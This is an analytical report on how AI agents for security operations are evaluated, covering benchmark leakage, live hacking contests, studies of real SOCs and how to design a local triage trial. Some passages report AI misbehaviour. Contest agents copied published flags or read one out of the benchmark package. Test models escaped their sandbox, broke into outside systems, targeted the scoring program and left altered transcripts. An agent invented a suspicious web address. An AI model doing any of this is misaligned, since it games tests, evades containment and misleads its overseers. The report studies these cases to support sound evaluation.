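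False alarms are harder to compare. ExCyTIn-Bench, the SIABench incidents, APTInvestBench and the unguided hunt all contain a real attack, which favors an agent that always assumes there is one. SIR-Bench and the SIABench alerts include harmless cases, but attacks make up 60% of the first set and 41% of the second, a far higher share than in a working SOC.

The attacks in these tests are also mostly simulations or replays. Nie and colleagues describe a common tradeoff in security datasets, where real data is closer to practice but artificial data is easier to control and repeat. Wang and colleagues could compare seven logging conditions because they generated the logs themselves. A hospital could do a smaller comparison with an old incident its analysts understand well, removing one log source at a time and running the agent several times on the remaining logs.

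## Test data that models have already seen

A hospital that tests a model on an old incident, such as the QakBot intrusion, has to consider whether the model's training data included accounts of it. Data leakage occurs when test items or their answers reach a model through its training data or through search during the test.

### How the answers reach a model

The most direct way for test data to enter a model's training data is through the test file itself. CTIBench, PrimeVul and many other security benchmarks are free to download, so a company that collects web pages and code to train a model can collect them too.

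A model can also learn a benchmark's answers without seeing the benchmark, if its training data includes the sources behind the questions. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, GPT-4 wrote SecEval's questions from sources including textbooks, official documentation, the CWE catalogue and ATT&CK. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this kind of contamination endemic in cybersecurity, law and clinical genomics, because the facts behind an answer key have to be public before anyone can write the question. In security, nearly all such material is public, including CVE records, ATT&CK pages, the code changes that fix open-source flaws, and the solutions that competitors post after hacking contests.

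Security training adds text with a higher concentration of the same material. *MiST* trains models on text generated from about 157,000 CVE records, ATT&CK, CWE and other sources, then tests them on benchmarks that draw on the same catalogues. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter MiST model, before its last general training stage, with Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | MiST-8B |
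|---|---|---|
| CTIBench quiz | 58.2% | 78.9% |
| AthenaBench, ATT&CK techniques | 9.4% | 60.2% |
| AthenaBench, threat actor | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| PrimeVul, correct pairs | 2.0% | 14.0% |

The largest gain by far is in naming ATT&CK techniques, where the answers come from a catalogue that the training covered. Learning the expected answer format may also account for some of this gain. The developers reasonably describe their results as evidence of better security knowledge and structured analysis, not of readiness for live operations.

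An agent with web access can find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this: the search results may reveal the benchmark's name, the agent may open the question's source article, or it may find the question together with its answer. GPT-5 did the second on AthenaBench when it linked to the ATT&CK page behind the answer key. Angulo and colleagues add that the answer may already be in the test environment, for example when a project's version history contains the fix.

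### How often researchers leave leakage open

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. About half of the papers use models for security work, and the rest study the security of the models themselves. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common faults, including data leakage.

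| Verdict on leakage | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 15 | 20.8% |
| Partly present | 5 | 6.9% |
| Likely present | 27 | 37.5% |
| Total | 47 | 65.2% |

The paper elsewhere gives 57% for leakage, which doesn't match any combination of these rows. More importantly, most of the 47 verdicts are based on dates. The reviewers chose "likely present" if, for example, the test data was online before the training cutoff of a model trained on large parts of the web. The cutoff is the date after which a developer stops collecting training data. Even "present" could mean that experts widely assume, without proof, that a source is in the training data. Only 10 of the 47 papers discussed leakage. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers seldom rule leakage out, but it does not show how often leakage raised a score.

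Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by fine-tuning CodeT5+, a small code model, on three vulnerability datasets, then repeating the training with part of the test data mixed in. Adding 20% of the test items raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the share added.

These figures come from a setting that favours memorisation. CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked functions and their labels ten times, in a training set made up entirely of similar examples. A large model trained on the same file once, among billions of web pages, might memorise much less of it. The experiment shows that leakage can produce a gain as large as many published improvements, but it does not justify subtracting 0.1 from a commercial model's F1.

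### Filtering the training data

Developers can search training data for test items and delete them. MiST's developers first removed the CVE records used in two CTIBench tasks, along with code linked to the fixes in PrimeVul's test data. They also kept multiple-choice questions out of the text they generated, so their models would not learn the test format. Finally, they deleted every training sample that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Together these steps removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples.

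This percentage is not a leakage rate, since a sample may share 13 words with a test only because both quote an official definition. Other samples can give away an answer and still pass the filter. For example, the expected answer to CTIBench's description of Janicab is four ATT&CK techniques, and a training text that lists the same four in different words would get through. The developers acknowledge that the filter misses paraphrases. The filter also covers only the data they added, not the much larger collection used to train the original Qwen models.

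### Asking a model to recite the test

Outsiders usually cannot see a company's training data, but they can check whether a model has memorized a test. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first half of each of 100 functions from PrimeVul and asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 commit messages. No model completed any item, even when the researchers accepted answers with a 75% overlap in words.

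Evertz and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the models had not been trained on PrimeVul. It is evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model can learn that a well-known function had a flaw without being able to reproduce the code. Companies also train chat models in ways that can discourage recitation. The researchers tried to get around this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 complete messages, and it still recited none.

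Other models reproduce far more test data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, then kept writing after its answer. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in its input.

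ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. In one run it wrote out four HumanEval problems in their original order and copied a typing error from one of them. The paper then recalculates each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong:

adjusted score = correct answers to items with no detected leak / all items

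The table gives averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when scores are adjusted for leakage, so leakage can affect which model appears to be best. But the adjusted score does not measure what a model could do without the leak, because it gives no credit for leaked items the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval is 3.66%, or 6 of 164 problems, but those six were the only ones without a detected leak, and ERNIE solved them all. On OpenBookQA, it correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions without a detected leak. Some of these items may also have leaked without the model reciting them, so only new questions could show how good ERNIE is.

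None of the 20 benchmarks is about security. The losses also range from 1.3 to 16.6 points, so no standard correction applies to CTIBench or PrimeVul. However, researchers could run the same test on those benchmarks with any publicly available base model.

If a model does not recite test data, researchers can still check whether it has seen the questions by changing them slightly. The same paper reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% on 89 programming tasks and 68.0% on versions with altered requirements or starting code. Familiarity with the originals could explain the drop, but so could changes that made the tasks harder.

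### Comparing older and newer cases

Another check is to compare a model's scores on vulnerabilities that became public before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, it may be relying on memory. *JavaVulBench* (2026) labels test items for each model as "risky" if they date from before its cutoff and "clean" if they date from after it, and reports an F1 score for the clean items alone.

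Several security studies have compared models' results on vulnerabilities from before and after the training cutoff and found little difference. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, 58 from before the cutoff and 42 from after it. The agent reproduced 45% or 52% of the later flaws, depending on the model's setting, and the paper found no link between success and the cutoff. With so few cases, though, a gap of up to about 20 points could be due to chance. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of simulated attacks, also found no consistent advantage on older vulnerabilities.

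Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, reached the same conclusion with 834 samples of kernel code, 206 of them from 2025. Their result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best model was right only 52.1% of the time and guessing would score 50%, which left little room for its score to fall on unseen code. Their explanation for the missing advantage is more useful. Many vulnerabilities in their test also appear by CVE number in popular training datasets, but in 84% of these cases the dataset lacks the vulnerable function or links it to something else. A shared CVE number therefore doesn't prove that a model has seen the answer.

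Two studies found that high scores stayed high on new data. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested agents that separate real vulnerabilities from a code analyser's false alarms. On five projects whose flaws and fixes came 10 to 12 months after the training cutoff, an agent had an F1 of 95.5%. The study also gave three models only the file names from an older benchmark, and they guessed the labels no better than chance. It also searched the agents' steps for phrases such as "training data", but this check is much weaker because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. *Trident* (2026) repeated a malware test on nearly 5,000 samples from 2026 and detected about the same share as before. It reused the old harmless files, so the test does not cover false alarms on new software.

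These results are a good reason not to assume that every score on public data is inflated. They don't rule out inflated scores on question-and-answer tests, where memorization helps most directly.

Date-based tests also depend on knowing when a model's training data ends and when each flaw became public. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used flaws disclosed in September and October 2025, but the exact cutoffs of its models were unknown, and later updates might have added newer information. The paper argues that leakage is unlikely because no model found the flaw that had been public longest. This argument is weak because a model can fail to find a flaw that was in its training data. The date on a CVE record can also mislead, because open-source projects often publish a fix before the record appears, and a flaw that looks new may already be in the training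 data. *Patch-to-PoC* avoids this problem by using the date of the fix.

Even with exact dates, newer cases may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to memory, including changes in the threats themselves.

### Reused and live hacking contests

The clearest gap between results on old and new test material comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors solve security puzzles to find a hidden string of text called a flag. The puzzles are closer to attacking than to defending, but they show how public solutions affect results. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered AI agents in five live contests in July and August 2025, before anyone had posted solutions. They compared the results with those on NYU CTF Bench, which uses puzzles from 2017 to 2023. Each agent had three attempts at a puzzle and could spend about $3 on each attempt.

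| Model and agent program | Reused puzzles solved | Live puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Every combination solved at least twice as large a share of the reused puzzles as of the live ones. However, Lee and colleagues did not match the puzzles for difficulty. They compared the contests by their weights on CTFtime, a website that ranks teams. These weights depend on who takes part, how teams place and how the community votes, and they apply to a whole contest instead of a single puzzle. The average weight was 31.64 for the reused contests and 39.64 for the live ones, which suggests that the live puzzles were somewhat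 harder. The live percentages also correspond to only 9 to 17 solved puzzles per combination. Lee and colleagues rightly call the comparison suggestive. The models are also old, so the 6.3% does not show what current agents can do.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told agents not to use prior knowledge of the puzzle and to rely on their own reasoning. The share of reused puzzles solved fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which they take as a sign that the agents had been recalling solutions. But an instruction cannot remove what a model has memorized, and this one may also have kept the agents from using general security knowledge that they needed.

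The effect of web search is much easier to establish because the agents' logs record it. With search, D-CIPHER's success rate on the reused puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or from 68 to about 130 solved puzzles across the three models. The logs contain 71 cases in which the agent found a published solution, and in 63 of these it copied the flag. One agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it. Copying could therefore account for the whole gain. The agents were partly following instructions, since the prompt required every plan to begin with a web search and its example suggested looking for "techniques and solutions".

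Live contests prevent this kind of copying, but each one ends after a few days, and nobody can rerun it under the same conditions with a newer model. A continuously updated benchmark is easier to repeat. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to turn new CVE records into repair tasks, each with a working copy of the vulnerable program and tests for the fix. The system builds a task in 48 minutes on average, compared with 5 to 24 hours for an expert.

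LiveCVEBench uses recent vulnerabilities, so it is more current than older tests. When people checked its versions of 454 vulnerabilities, 66.2% passed. The selection process favours flaws with a public patch or a published demonstration, and an agent with web access could look up the patch. The process also rules out many flaws that involve special hardware or commercial software, so the benchmark leaves out much of what a hospital runs.

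### Private questions and agents' logs

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test secret prevents only the leakage of the test items themselves. If the hospital wrote its own private questions from the CISA and FBI advisory, a model could not have trained on the questions, but it could still have memorized the advisory. Private questions about the hospital's own unpublished incidents would avoid this problem. However, outsiders cannot check a secret test's answer key.

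Whether an agent finds answers during a test depends on what it does in that particular run, so no one can rule it out in advance, and someone has to read the logs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts at 240 contest puzzles by six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two language models traced each flag to where it first appeared and looked for an attack that would explain it.

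The logs contained evidence of such an attack for 62–87% of the flags that the agents recovered, depending on the benchmark. Requiring this evidence lowered the models' scores by 17.4–22.6% and changed their ranking. Most of the flags without it were not leaks. Some were in a file that the agent could open directly, which is a fault in the puzzle. People reviewed 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and judged that the model had worked out 115 and recalled 9 from training.

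Testers cannot detect every case of recall from logs, because an agent that remembers a published solution and carries out each step looks the same as one that discovered the solution itself. Logs can also be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that they had targeted the scoring program. The investigators also found that some of the transcripts had been altered. The test used deliberately relaxed safety settings, so the incident does not indicate how often this happens, but it shows why testers also need to monitor the environment from outside.

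### When prior knowledge is fair

An analyst who looks up a CVE is doing the job properly, and so is a model that remembers the record or searches for it. Angulo and colleagues therefore count earlier access to information as contamination only when a model reaches its score by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure.

The same result can therefore support one claim but not another. GPT-5, for example, did much better at attribution on AthenaBench with web search than without it. The score with search is the relevant one if the hospital wants a tool that connects its evidence to published research, even if GPT-5 sometimes found the original report. Neither score is enough if the hospital wants help on the first day of a new campaign. For that, it would need results on incidents from after the training cutoff, with search limited to pages online on the day of the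 attack.

Published scores rarely come with the information needed to tell these cases apart. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% of these documents fully described how test items had been kept out of the training data. Of the 21 documents covering tests in which a model could have found answers during the test, 5% fully described how this had been prevented. The coders often disagreed, so these percentages are approximate. Angulo and colleagues propose that a short form accompany every score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer, since it will often be the only honest answer for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

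## Results in working security teams

Testing models on live work avoids much of the leakage problem, because no model has trained on new alerts. Several groups have studied analysts who use language models on the job or in controlled trials. Most of these studies record how often analysts use a model or how quickly they close cases, and few check whether the analysts were right.

### Use of a model at work

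*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts were volunteers from eSentire, which monitors other organisations' networks, and the study had no comparison group. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the work. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, typically asking what a command does, and 22% asked GPT-4 to write or improve text. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

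Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to verdicts, and CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* repeats the point. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 often lacked the facts for a verdict, because it had no access to eSentire's systems and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. The number of analysts using it each month rose from 4 to a peak of 25, but one person sent about 600 of the queries and 13 people stopped within two months. Singh and colleagues did not measure speed or accuracy, so their study shows that analysts used GPT-4 but not whether it improved their work.

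*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's drafts with the reports analysts filed. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's security operations center (SOC) for 14 months. They built an agent that investigates an alert in the SOC's logs and outside databases, then drafts a report. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with the small open model GLM-4.7-Flash, and could read data but not change anything. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work.

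Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 tickets of their own choosing between April and July 2026.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |

Analysts often kept the agent's evidence but changed its conclusion. The agent labelled 40 alerts "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students commonly run it on the university's network, but the agent had no way to look this up. In seven other cases, the agent judged the alert malicious and the analyst judged it benign. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six a matter of judgement. Nobody re-examined the tickets independently, so the 67% figure measures how often the agent and analysts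 agreed, not how often the agent was correct.

### Time saved and correct answers

Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 university tickets. Before the trial, each estimated how long a ticket took without the agent. The first estimated about 15 minutes and had a median time of 7.6 minutes with the agent. The second estimated 10 to 20 minutes and had a median of 9.9. The third estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and had a median of 20.6. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30–50%, but the third analyst's times show no clear saving, and all the comparisons depend on the analysts' own estimates. However, the recorded times include interruptions, so the agent may have saved more time than the medians suggest.

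Microsoft has a much larger dataset on Security Copilot, its AI assistant for SOCs. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, using 95,522 incidents. Relative to the comparison group, adopters took 3% longer to resolve incidents in the first month, 13% less time in the second and 30% less from the third month on. Only the 30% reduction was statistically significant (p = 0.049), and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 51%.

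The three researchers, all Microsoft employees, acknowledge that an organisation may adopt Copilot at the same time as it hires more analysts or buys other tools. Their study also doesn't measure whether incidents were resolved correctly, so closing a real attack as a false alarm would count as a fast resolution. In its marketing, Microsoft presents the result more simply, as a 30% reduction that organisations using Copilot "report".

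*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a second Microsoft study, also looked at how often teams reopened incidents, which can be a sign of earlier mistakes. Adoption of generative AI was associated with a statistically significant drop in reopenings, but the researchers could not rule out other causes. Reopenings are also a poor measure of missed attacks, because nobody reopens an incident if the mistake stays hidden.

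A randomized trial avoids the bias that arises when security teams choose for themselves whether to adopt a tool. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that, in such a trial, analysts using an agent from Dropzone AI finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the trial scored 148 participants against experts' answers, and Dropzone AI supported the project but did not influence its findings. The trial covered escalated alerts, where a person has to validate a malicious finding, according to a statement quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The accuracy gain may not carry over to the harmless alerts that take up most of a SOC's time.

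### When reviewers follow a wrong verdict

A reviewer can catch an error only if something prompts a check and the check is quick. At the university, the agent once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The invented address looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered the mistake only by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts also used the agent more once they could easily check its work. They brought it only three tickets in the first four weeks, when it described its lookups in words. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it consulted, which the model could not invent. Use grew to nearly half of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks, although the researchers and analysts also changed the agent's instructions during that time.

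In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how an AI agent's wrong verdicts affect the analysts who see them. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product with 167 outside security analysts, who each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, a second group of 52 worked without AI, and a third group of 59 got the emails in the agent's order without knowing an agent was involved. The agent had judged all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts with plausible explanations. The table shows how often analysts in the first two groups misjudged an email.

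| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong with the agent | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |

The agent's correct "harmless" verdicts prevented many false alarms, but its wrong ones nearly tripled the share of attacks that analysts missed. The differences in the other two rows could be due to chance. Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right, so agreeing was usually sensible, and haste need not explain the increase in missed attacks.

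Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent judges harmless. Judging by the trial's figures, analysts would probably catch more malicious emails if they read those too, although Bono argues that they would gain little. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80. Analysts who see only the flagged emails confirm about 70 and miss the 20 it didn't flag. If they also read the rest, they catch about 11 of those 20, for a total of 81, close to the 79% that analysts found without the agent. However, they also have to spend time reading all the harmless emails.

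The trial's main result was that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About four-fifths of that gain came from hiding the emails that the agent had cleared. The result is based on an agent that makes no mistakes. With 80% precision and recall, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and a fifth of the emails malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many per minute.

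In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 SOC practitioners said they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks they might miss by relying on a model. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were more consistent.

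### Microsoft's Threat Research Agent

Some systems build checks into the draft before an analyst sees it. Chen and colleagues describe one that Microsoft's threat intelligence team uses every day, the Threat Research Agent. It starts from a single article about an incident:

1. A language model writes search queries and collects related pages from the web and private databases.
2. Further model steps discard pages that are irrelevant or add little.
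3. The model drafts a report with citations.
4. Checking programs compare details such as file hashes with outside sources, including VirusTotal, a database of malware scans.
5. Analysts follow the citations, correct the draft and suggest more searches. The team uses their corrections to improve the system's instructions.

A check against VirusTotal could catch a version number that the model has mistaken for the fingerprint of a malicious file. The check is less useful for new malware, which may not be in the database yet. The table compares two models, each alone and inside the system, on the CyberThreat-Eval tests.

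| Measure | GPT-4o: alone → in the system | o3-mini: alone → in the system |
|---|---|---|
| IoC precision | 82.4% → 85.0% | 85.0% → 88.6% |
| ATT&CK technique precision | 27.9% → 30.7% | 34.8% → 41.9% |
| ATT&CK technique recall | 22.7% → 21.6% | 17.6% → 15.6% |
| Accuracy of text on attackers (1–5) | 1.5 → 2.7 | 3.7 → 3.9 |
| Total time for IoCs | 10 → 38 min | 126 → 159 min |

The paper's main text reports a gain of 26 percentage points in IoC precision, but its detailed results show gains of two to five points. The checks removed wrong techniques and a few right ones. For every 100 techniques in the answer key, a reviewer of o3-mini's draft would have about 22 wrong ones to delete instead of 33, and 84 missing ones to find instead of 82. The clearest improvement was in GPT-4o's text about attackers, which had been too sparse to use.

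The system can also find facts that analysts overlook. One expert had read several articles about an attack without noticing that many MikroTik network devices came with an administrator account that had no password. The agent's draft included this fact, which explained how the attackers got in. But Chen and colleagues do not compare analysts working with and without the system, so the hours it saves are unknown. They also do not separate the effect of the experts' feedback from that of the searches and database checks.

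### The cost of an answer

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models on cost as well as correctness. In its defensive test, an agent searches logs in Splunk, a widely used log-search program, to answer 31 questions about two simulated attacks. The agent can also pay for outside lookups, such as a domain's ownership history. Each model attempted every question three times in mid-2026, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The table shows each model's total cost and tool calls for all 93 attempts.

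| Model | Score | Cost | Tool calls | Score without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $28.80 | 603 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $33.66 | 1,567 | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $32.04 | 309 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $56.42 | 1,481 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | $43.50 | 4,450 | not tested |

DeepSeek v4 Flash used roughly ten times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.8, cost more in total and scored lower. Doubling its spending limit raised its score by less than one point. A tighter limit of $0.80 per attempt would have lowered GPT-5.5's score to 74.1%, but Claude Opus 4.8's only to 91.3%.

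Tool access can reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 when both could search the logs but scored far below it when neither could. The test data may also have leaked into the models' training data, since the dataset has been public since 2017 and three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, got about half the points without seeing any logs.

These costs exclude the time an analyst spends reading the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per attempt, which would pay for 19 seconds of review by an analyst whose time costs $60 an hour. A slightly more expensive model is therefore the better choice if its answers are quicker to check. The model's cost matters more when it reads every alert. At 31 cents each, the 25,000 daily alerts at the supercomputing centre in Illinois would cost about $7,700 a day, so a cheap first filter would be worth having.

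In Chen and colleagues' test, o3-mini took 13 times as long as GPT-4o to extract IoCs, but its precision was 2.6 percentage points higher. A team writing a report for the next day could accept that delay, but a team trying to stop an intruder might not.

### A local trial for alert triage

Suppose the hospital wants a model to dismiss harmless alerts so that analysts see only the rest. It should set its error limits before the trial, since a team that has already seen the results may be tempted to choose limits that the model meets. It might require 95% recall and allow at most 50 false alarms a day. The trial could then run in three steps:

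1. **Recent local cases.** The model judges alerts from after its training cutoff, using only the logs available at the time. Two analysts label the same alerts without seeing its verdicts.
2. **Silent running.** For several weeks the model judges every live alert, while analysts work as usual and do not see the results. This measures false alarms, cost and speed at the hospital's real base rate.
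3. **A search for missed attacks.** Experienced analysts investigate a random sample of the alerts that the model dismissed. They receive these mixed with flagged alerts and without the verdicts, because Bono's trial showed how a wrong "harmless" verdict can mislead a reviewer.

The hospital should also record which attacks its analysts miss in the first two steps, because a model that misses 5% of attacks may still be an improvement if they miss more.

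Recall is the hardest figure to establish, because it depends on the number of real attacks in the trial, however many alerts there are. Let q be the model's true miss rate. If the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of n attacks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the upper bound is about 3/n. With no misses in 60 attacks, the miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

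| Recall to support | Attacks needed with no misses | Attacks needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Microsoft's phishing agent caught all 11 malicious emails in Bono's pool but missed about 20% of malicious emails in Microsoft's larger internal samples. A perfect result on so few cases is weak evidence, because catching 11 out of 11 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%.

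A small trial can also lead the hospital to reject a good model. A model with a true recall of 99% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 attacks. The hospital would do better to plan a larger trial and decide in advance how many misses to allow.

Few organisations have enough separate attacks to support a claim about recall. The Illinois centre found three successful attacks in its alerts over about 19 months, and at that rate it would take about 31 years to collect 59. Counting alerts would not help, because nearly all of its attack alerts came from one break-in and are not independent cases. The hospital could hire testers to stage attacks on its network, but the result would support a recall claim only for the kinds of attack they staged. The staged attacks would also need to differ from one another, because sixty versions of one phishing email would provide little more evidence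 than one.

Sampling dismissed alerts gives a useful estimate of recall only where attacks are fairly common. If a sample of 3,000 contains no attack, up to 0.1% of all dismissed alerts could still be attacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts a day, the model flags 480 attacks a month and dismisses about 28,000 alerts, of which at most 28 would be attacks. Recall would therefore be at least about 94%. The Illinois centre received about 750,000 alerts a month, of which fewer than 60 on average came from successful attacks. A 0.1% limit there would allow 750 missed attack alerts, so a sample with no attacks would provide almost no evidence about recall.

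A passing result applies to the system as it was during the trial. When Kassianik and colleagues reran three GPT-5.6 models later in July 2026, scores on the defensive test fell by 12 to 14 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol dropping from 91.4% to 78.8%. The status of the researchers' OpenAI account had changed in between, and they could not determine whether this, a change at OpenAI or something else caused the drop. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, and at intervals even if nothing seems to have changed. It can reuse stored attacks for most of these tests, but after a change in logging it would have to stage new ones, because the old records may contain evidence that its systems no longer collect.
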